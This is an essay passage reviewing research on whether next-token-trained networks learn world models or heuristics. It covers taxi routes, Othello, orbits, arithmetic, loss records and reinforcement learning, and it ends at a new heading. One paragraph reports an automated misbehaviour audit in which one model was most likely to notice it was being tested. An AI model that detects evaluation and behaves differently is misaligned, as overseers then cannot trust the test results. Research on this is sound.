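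*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. In its version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full. A test that checks only whether the next move is legal would give this model an almost perfect score.

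### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran a more realistic test with New York taxi rides. They converted each ride into a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", then trained transformers to predict the next token. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the city.

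Both networks did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes that the shortest-path network generated between new pairs of intersections were the shortest possible. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the taxi could still reach its destination.

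| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, shortest-path network | Valid routes, random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. If the test routes were about as long, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect about a third of them. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk network handled detours much better. It had more training data and more weights, but the extra weights don't explain the difference, because an equally large network trained on slightly varied shortest paths also broke down.

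Even the random-walk network seemed to have a poor map. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. On a test of whether the networks' predictions followed this rule, the random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1 and the shortest-path network 0.10. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

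In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk network and found an accurate map after all. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the network's internal position from one intersection beside the destination to another. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

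The network's weakness is tracking the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. When a taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data, the signal for its current position weakens. Another intersection's representation can then become the most active, and the network may predict a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes with only legal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Most of the detour failures remained, so the weak signal may not be the only cause.

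For the two networks trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with the same accuracy, and these networks almost never succeeded on the detour test. The heuristics objection therefore seems to apply to these two but not to the random-walk network, although all three predicted legal turns almost perfectly.

### The inductive bias probe

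Another way to find out what a model has learned is to teach it something new and see how it generalises. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version of this test an inductive bias probe. It fine-tunes the model on a small invented dataset and examines its answers to new inputs, whereas an ordinary probe reads the model's activations.

Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a line of five positions, and a model reads a list of its moves, with R for right and L for left. The lists "R" and "R R L" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled examples. A model that generalises by position should give both lists the same label. It should also give different labels to some pairs of lists that end at different positions. They repeated this with 100 datasets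 and calculated two scores:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB and D-IB are both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a model that always answered "1" would get a perfect score on R-IB but 0 on D-IB.

The table gives results for transformers and for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates an internal state. Vafa and colleagues trained all of these models on next-token prediction.

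| Task and network | Top prediction is legal | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five positions, transformer | 100% | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Five positions, LSTM | 100% | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Othello, transformer | 99.9% | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Othello, LSTM | 99.6% | 0.563 | 0.610 |

A transformer that started the Othello test with random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so pretraining had not improved either score. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping together states with the same legal next moves. On the line, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 would be grouped together because the counter can move either way from each. The Othello transformer was worse at distinguishing between boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than between boards with different ones (0.625). All five kinds of network in the study showed such a gap in both tasks. But 0.458 is well above zero, so the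 transformer retained some information about the board that didn't affect which moves were legal next.

A network can also group intersections by their legal moves and still have a map. In the random-walk taxi network, 91% of intersections had representations closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, but the network could still distinguish individual intersections. Beckmann and colleagues think the grouping helps, because a network that mixes up two intersections in the same group will still produce a legal turn.

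When there are many states, someone who understood the board perfectly might still get a worse D-IB score for reasonably guessing that similar boards have similar labels. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on meaningful questions about the board. Pretraining helped a great deal here, raising the transformer's accuracy at judging whether black or white had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%. If understanding means being able to use knowledge in new tasks, this is better evidence of it than the original Othello experiments provided, although the transformer needed further training to do the new task.

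### From orbits to forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They trained it on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits, with each coordinate assigned to one of 7,000 bins. It predicted the orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet would stay where it was.

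They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training examples. It predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all meaningless. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

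Vafa and colleagues' results show that the fine-tuned transformer's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. They also concluded that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. If a single set of predictions is bad enough, a method that can combine sines, cosines and exponentials may fit the errors with a different formula each time, so the results don't show that the transformer contained five separate rules.

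### Whether Newton's law was missing or lost

Later studies disagree about what went wrong. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the form of the data. A transformer that receives coordinates as token index numbers has to learn which positions are close together, and this model did so only roughly. A linear map from its token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points.

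Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise so that the networks would learn to handle their own small errors. Networks given 100 earlier positions learned Kepler's description, and probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from their activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). Probes for force were less accurate, with an R² of about 0.9.

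The results changed when a transformer could see only the current position and the one before it. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet is at (1, 0) on a circular orbit around the sun at (0, 0), and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. If it kept going in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). With a time step of 0.2 and an acceleration of 1 towards the sun, gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. A network given only two positions can't trace the curve from a long history, so computing the pull of gravity is more useful to it. With this input, probes for force reached an R² of about 0.999, while those for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The same kind of network, with the same objective, can therefore learn either description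 of the orbit. This set-up was simpler than the original, with one planet at a time and a single time step. The transformers with longer histories predicted more accurately, although they represented force less precisely.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that pretraining taught the network the relevant physics and fine-tuning destroyed that knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained only a linear probe. The correlation between the probe's output and the inverse-square law was above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning had made the network discard changing quantities such as speed and distance and rely on constant ones such as mass. This fits the original results, since three of the five meaningless formulas contain a mass but no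 distance.

The two explanations may differ less than they seem to. An ordinary correlation of 0.90 accounts for about 81% of the variation, and Liu and colleagues regarded even an R² of 0.9, or 90%, as only a partial representation of force. Both studies also relied on probes, which can't show whether a network uses the information they find. A more convincing test would be to change the force in the network's activations and see whether the predicted orbit changed accordingly.

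If Internò and colleagues are right, the inductive bias probe can miss information that a network has. But fine-tuning is a common way to give a model a new task, so a network that loses its representation of physics as soon as someone fine-tunes it still has a practical limitation. It might represent force but be unable to use it for other tasks.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

The arithmetic networks described earlier learned only from sums. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four general language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, do simple arithmetic. It found that the models combined many rules, each of which only narrowed down the answer, rather than using a single procedure like column addition or a table of memorised answers.

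In Llama 3 8B, one neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and makes all the answers in that range more probable. If another neuron did the same for answers that end in 8, the two together would raise the probability of 158, 168 and 178 the most, and a few more rules could single out 158.

About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule, though they counted an overlap of just over 60% as a match. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many problems without a given rule because several rules contributed to each answer.

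More of the rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. In another model, Pythia, the rules developed gradually over training, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

This is good evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce heuristics even for a task with a short, exact method. However, these models read each number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama 3 8B) as a single token, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read digits separately might do arithmetic differently.

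### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT represents the board, but that doesn't show how it works out what is on each square. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager, 2024) found that it seems to combine many rules about small areas. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the mistake. The network's estimate for a square often rises and falls several times between layers, as we would expect if it were adding up many unreliable clues.

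Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the far end. Individual neurons in three of the layers accurately detected about 75% of the 1,036 such patterns. Switching off one of these neurons usually had only a small effect. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corner moves are rarely legal early in a game. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses only heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also uses a simpler algorithm.

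This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. A network can work out the board with heuristics and then use the board to choose its moves.

Some commenters also questioned whether a set of local rules really differs from an algorithm. An ordinary program might check every square for legal moves in a loop. If a computer ran all those checks at once, an observer would see many separate local tests, even though a few lines of code generated them. Othello-GPT also has to do much of its work in parallel, because it has too few layers to follow a game move by move. One commenter suggested that a set of rules amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later project, describes such rules. Each is true when a certain number of discs must flip in a certain direction before the line reaches a disc of the other colour.

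A small set of rules can also be enough to answer many arithmetic problems. There are 500,500 additions of non-negative whole numbers with answers below 1,000. A model could get all of them right with 110 rules that always applied correctly: 100 for the tens range of the answer (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) and ten for its last digit. It would be odd to deny that such a model knows how to add numbers of this size. But the rules would not work for answers of 1,000 or more, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length.

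### Small models, narrow data and people

Most of these networks were small by current standards and were trained on only one kind of data, so a large model trained on many kinds of text might do better. But size alone does not guarantee this, since Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of heuristics in a model with 70 billion weights. In tests by Beckmann and colleagues, the smaller random-walk taxi networks handled detours better than the large one.

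Variety in the data seems to matter more. Training on random walks produced a much better map than training on shortest paths, even in networks of the same size. Liu makes a similar argument about orbits in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* An ellipse is enough to predict a planet's path but not a chaotic system, while Newton's laws apply to both. A network that had to predict many kinds of motion would therefore be more likely to learn those laws. Ordinary text is far more varied than lists of orbits, so the orbit experiment may be a poor guide to language models.

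Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't explain that the numbers were forces. Presumably the models could state Newton's law if asked, but didn't recognise that it applied here. That is still a failure to use knowledge in a new task, but it doesn't show that they lacked the knowledge, and newer models may do better.

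People fail to transfer what they know, too. Liu points out that anyone can predict the path of a ball without knowing Newton's equations. Kepler could not have passed the force test either, though he understood something about orbits. Failing one new task is therefore evidence of how far a system's understanding extends, not proof that it understands nothing. People did eventually get from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law, and Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that his team was asking only whether AI had made that step so far, not whether it could.

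### How to tell heuristics from a general model

A large set of heuristics can be as accurate as a general model on familiar data, so researchers have to compare the two on cases where their predictions would differ.

| Test | Many narrow heuristics | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| Make a familiar task longer or more unusual | Accuracy collapses where the rules run out | The method still works, apart from slips in carrying it out |
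| Change one internal state | A few related predictions change | Every prediction that depends on that state changes to match |
| Fine-tune on a few examples of a new task | The answers follow different rules in different samples | The answers follow the same rule in every sample |
| Add new cases to the training data | Each kind of case needs new rules | Existing parts of the network handle most new cases |

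The first test can mislead if it looks only at behaviour. The taxi network trained on random walks and the networks trained on shortest paths all made mistakes on unusual routes, but reinforcing the random-walk network's representation of its position corrected some of its mistakes. That would be hard to explain if it had no map. Interventions that correct errors are therefore particularly informative, since almost any damage to a network can cause errors.

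Fine-tuning may destroy the information the test is meant to measure, so researchers should check for this. They could probe the network for that information before and after fine-tuning, as Internò and colleagues did, or fine-tune only a small part of the network.

For many models, the evidence will probably be mixed about whether they rely on general representations or shallow heuristics. When researchers edit Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves change appropriately, which is evidence that it uses a general model of the game. But it seems to work out the state of the board from many local rules. For a model like this, asking which parts are general, and over what range of cases, is more useful than asking whether the whole model is general or heuristic.

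## Whether lower prediction error means more understanding

If predicting text well requires a model of what produced it, models with lower loss should usually understand more. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) supported this idea by plotting language models' average benchmark scores against how well they compressed text and fitting a straight line. But companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. In November 2026, OpenAI released a record going back to GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a measure of progress.

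### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki thinks later training mostly harnesses intelligence that prediction has created. If he is right, a base model's loss should indicate how much of that intelligence it has. He proposes that companies use this loss to compare models and to set shared safety limits. OpenAI measured 13 base models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data.

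The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others from the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is e^−loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Log-perplexity (mean loss) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
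|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 0.47 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 0.48 |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a whole file. When the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the total loss on a 1,000-token file falls by 230, so the better model gives the file a probability about 10^100 times as high.

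Pachocki reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's report fits the claim that lower loss goes with greater ability, but it doesn't explain why the mathematical results appeared at 0.76 rather than 0.86.

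Cotra and Denain, writing with Cunningham for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second. Estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

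Part of the pattern may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used another, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the switch. If the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950, a model whose total loss on the file is 900 has a mean loss per token of 0.90 with the old tokenizer and about 0.95 with the new one, though it predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected switch could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the later fall look more sudden. It would not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

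The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. Critics also point out that newer models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their general progress.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's objection would hold even if OpenAI had measured everything perfectly. Loss describes the base model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. To show how much this leaves out, he compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 reports these figures from his article:

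| Model | Loss of its base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.279 for Claude and 0.904 for GPT-4o doesn't mean that Claude was the better predictor. But losses can be compared within each company. The three Claude models predicted equally well, but their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months. o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

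o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of steps before answering. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not, so they make a fairer test of what loss contributes. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher, as Pachocki would expect. It also came out later, and some of the 10 points may be due to better post-training.

These figures show that we can't read a system's ability from its base model's loss. They are consistent with Pachocki's claim about where the ability comes from. If reinforcement learning drew out abilities that o1's base model already had, o1's score would rise while the base model's loss stayed the same, as happened. But the figures would look the same if reinforcement learning had created those abilities from nothing.

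Kaplan also has some evidence that a stronger base model improves the results of later training. Anthropic post-trained four models together, from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 to the large Claude Fable 5.2, and scored their misbehaviour in an automated audit. The score fell steadily from 3.19 to 2.67 as the base models got larger and stronger. Kaplan calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

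### What an average hides

Loss can miss a large gain in reasoning because it is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires an inference, such as the result of a calculation or the name of a variable that a program defined much earlier. A model improves until it gives these tokens a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. Its loss on each of them falls from 2.303 to 0.105, but its mean loss falls by only

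(2.303 − 0.105) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0022

This reduction equals about five weeks of OpenAI's progress at its rate before 2026, or about five days at the later rate. A model could get the same reduction without reasoning any better if learning a little more about how programmers lay out their code raised the probability it gave each of the other 999 tokens by about 0.2%, for example from 0.500 to 0.501.

If a task needs ten such inferences in a row, a model that gets each one right with probability 0.1 will complete the task about once in 10 billion attempts, while a model with a probability of 0.9 will complete it about 35% of the time. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly while the mean loss hardly changes.

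A model can also have a high average loss and still be capable. Ivanov, a researcher who has compared the losses of open models, points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss, however capable it is otherwise, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. No company would build such a model, but Kaplan thinks a developer facing a limit on loss could raise its model's loss in more practical ways, such as changing how training ends, without weakening the finished system.

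Loss is also a poor measure of what a model can work out when it has room to write. According to Pachocki, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, doesn't reduce perplexity. Perplexity is measured by having a base model predict the next token of a file immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens about a problem first. However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, its models can do a wider range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. That is more direct support for a link between prediction and understanding as representation, because a model that writes nothing down has to hold the intermediate results in its internal states.

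### How much ability grows when loss does not

How large is the part of progress that loss misses? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated it for 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Their sizes ran from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights, and their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model on text from after its training ended, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the equation

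score = a + b × loss + c × release date

to the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The equation fitted well (R² = 0.90). The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, so of two models with equally good base models, one released a year later should score about seven points more. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as progress at the open frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

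Ivanov got about the same result whether he measured loss on code, web text or a miscellaneous mixture. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's use of code skews the results, at least for open models. He is less sure that the 52% applies to the leading companies' private models. We also can't tell from the estimate what caused the gain, because the release date stands in for everything other than loss that improved over time, including post-training data and the amount of computation a model uses to answer.

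OpenAI's loss fell sharply during 2026, but neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own showed a break at that time. If a given fall in loss always produced the same gain in ability, both should have risen just as sharply. The Swedish site Techkoll describes an explanation from Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich at METR in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They propose that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improvement in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have relied more on lower loss in some years and more on better use of output tokens in others.

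Mowshowitz interprets the loss record similarly. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so he credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models. "Nearly all" may be too strong if the change of tokenizer hid some of the improvement in prediction.

Capability scores began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. But reinforcement learning, the length of written reasoning and the computation per answer all increased within the same few months, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

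A difference in timing between companies might help identify what caused their capabilities to improve faster. In a late addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger notes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He asks whether Anthropic accelerated later because its large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning came later. That would fit the idea that this training caused the acceleration, rather than an industry-wide change. But Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between early 2025 and spring 2026, so better prediction may explain some of its acceleration too.

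### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes a division much like Pachocki's, in which pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply it. On this view, a base model can already do what the finished system does, but unreliably.

Yue and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, gave each model many attempts at every problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when only one attempt was allowed, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large. Yue and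 colleagues concluded that this training made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but did not enable them to solve problems the base model couldn't.

An example with two problems shows how the order can reverse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
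|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made this model far more useful, but has also made it give up on a method that occasionally solved problem B.

One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. The answers in one American mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses will include the right one about 23% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that standard, reinforcement learning kept its advantage even with many attempts.

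Another reply is that the training Yue and colleagues examined was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of task. The model then solved some problems it had previously failed on every attempt. However, it had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning before this training began, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to a base model alone.

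More recent systems train for even longer. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1's scores on mathematics, programming and software repair kept rising over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The company wanted the model to learn its abilities this way instead of by imitating another model. But these scores are for a single attempt at each problem, and both sides expect single-attempt scores to rise.

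The dispute depends partly on what it means for a base model to already have an ability. A language model gives some probability to every possible text within its length limit. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of 0.5, it will produce that exact proof about once in 10^301 attempts. A base model can therefore produce every proof that fits within its length limit, but this fact is useless for settling the dispute. The claim that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities needs a limit on the number of attempts, and whether the claim is true may depend on that limit.

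Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more probable, so the base model must sometimes succeed for it to work. But training on those successes can enable the model to solve harder problems. Suppose a base model gets each step of a calculation right half the time. It will complete a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If training on such problems raises its accuracy to 90% a step, and longer problems have the same kind of steps, it will complete a 20-step problem 12% of the time, compared with about once in a million before. Further training can then use those successes.

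In this example, the base model could already do every individual step, so Pachocki could say that training harnessed an existing ability. Someone else could just as fairly say that solving 20-step problems is a new ability, since the base model almost never did it. The individual steps matter more for the question of understanding. A model that sometimes carries out each step correctly on new problems, and not by luck, must have learned something about those steps from predicting text. Reliability over long chains of steps more plausibly comes from reinforcement learning.

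### What recent mathematics rules out

An unsolved conjecture is a demanding test of understanding because no text contains the answer. In December 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to Techkoll. The conjecture held that if a smooth four-dimensional shape can be continuously stretched into a sphere with creases allowed, it can also be turned into the standard sphere without creasing. Disproving it requires showing that at least one such shape cannot.

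If understanding means using what one represents in new tasks, a disproof of this kind rules out the strongest version of the limit claim, that no amount of pretraining and reinforcement learning can produce understanding. A sceptic who thinks understanding requires a grasp of meaning can accept the disproof and still deny that the model understands it, as Searle would. A sceptic about pretraining alone can credit the result to reinforcement learning, but that does not explain the small networks that learned to add or to track an Othello board when trained only to predict.

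The weaker claim that such training *could* produce understanding but usually produces something shallower has also become hard to defend for mathematics and programming. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, trained separately by two companies, scored 179.4 and 176.4 on Anthropic's capability index, far above o3's 149. The order of the two means little, because Anthropic tested its own model with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones.

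Neither result is evidence for or against the claim that next-token training is an inefficient way to reach understanding. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare next-token training with another method that used the same resources, and no other method has produced a system of similar ability.

The evidence is also consistent with the claim that understanding acquired this way has lasting faults. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures, but those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Progress on it did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it may have missed a change,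 but the pattern is what we would expect if training had made these systems much better at some kinds of problem than at others.

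## Failures traced to next-token training

If next-token training leaves lasting faults in a model, we should be able to predict some of them from the training task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Embers of Autoregression*. They compare language models to the human spine, which evolved in four-legged animals and often aches in people, who walk upright. A model adapted to predicting internet text should likewise make characteristic mistakes when people use it for something else.

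### Mistakes that favour probable text

One prediction was that models would do worse when the right answer was improbable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

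McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the decoded letters fit the right word nine times as well as a wrong one. If both words are equally common in that position, the right word has a probability of 0.9. If the wrong word is 100 times as common there, that probability falls to 9/109, or about 0.08. If the model had decoded the letters with certainty, the words' frequency would not affect its answer.

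Relying on what is common is sensible under uncertainty, and people do it when they read bad handwriting. The training objective therefore explains why the mistakes lean towards probable text, but not why GPT-4 was uncertain about such a simple cipher.

The training data explains some of these failures. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common online as one that shifts each letter by two. GPT-4 was much better at the common cipher, though the other is no more complicated. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Someone who knew the general procedure would find the two calculations about equally hard, so this is some evidence that GPT-4 lacked a reliable one, at least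 when answering a simple prompt. McCoy and colleagues claim that unusual tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. The model did almost as well on the rare versions of tasks as on the common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When the tasks were harder, it also did worse on the rare versions again, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

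Reasoning may fail to remove the effect because a model also writes its reasoning one probable token at a time, or because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that models that write out their steps are affected by both probability and memorisation, but also show signs of real reasoning.

These results are two years old, and the effect may be much smaller in 2026 models. A model that can run code can also decode a cipher with a short program. But if the explanation from Bayes' rule is right, some bias towards probable answers should remain wherever a model is unsure. The failures look like uneven performance rather than missing understanding, since o1 was able to do the rare tasks most of the time.

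### The reversal curse

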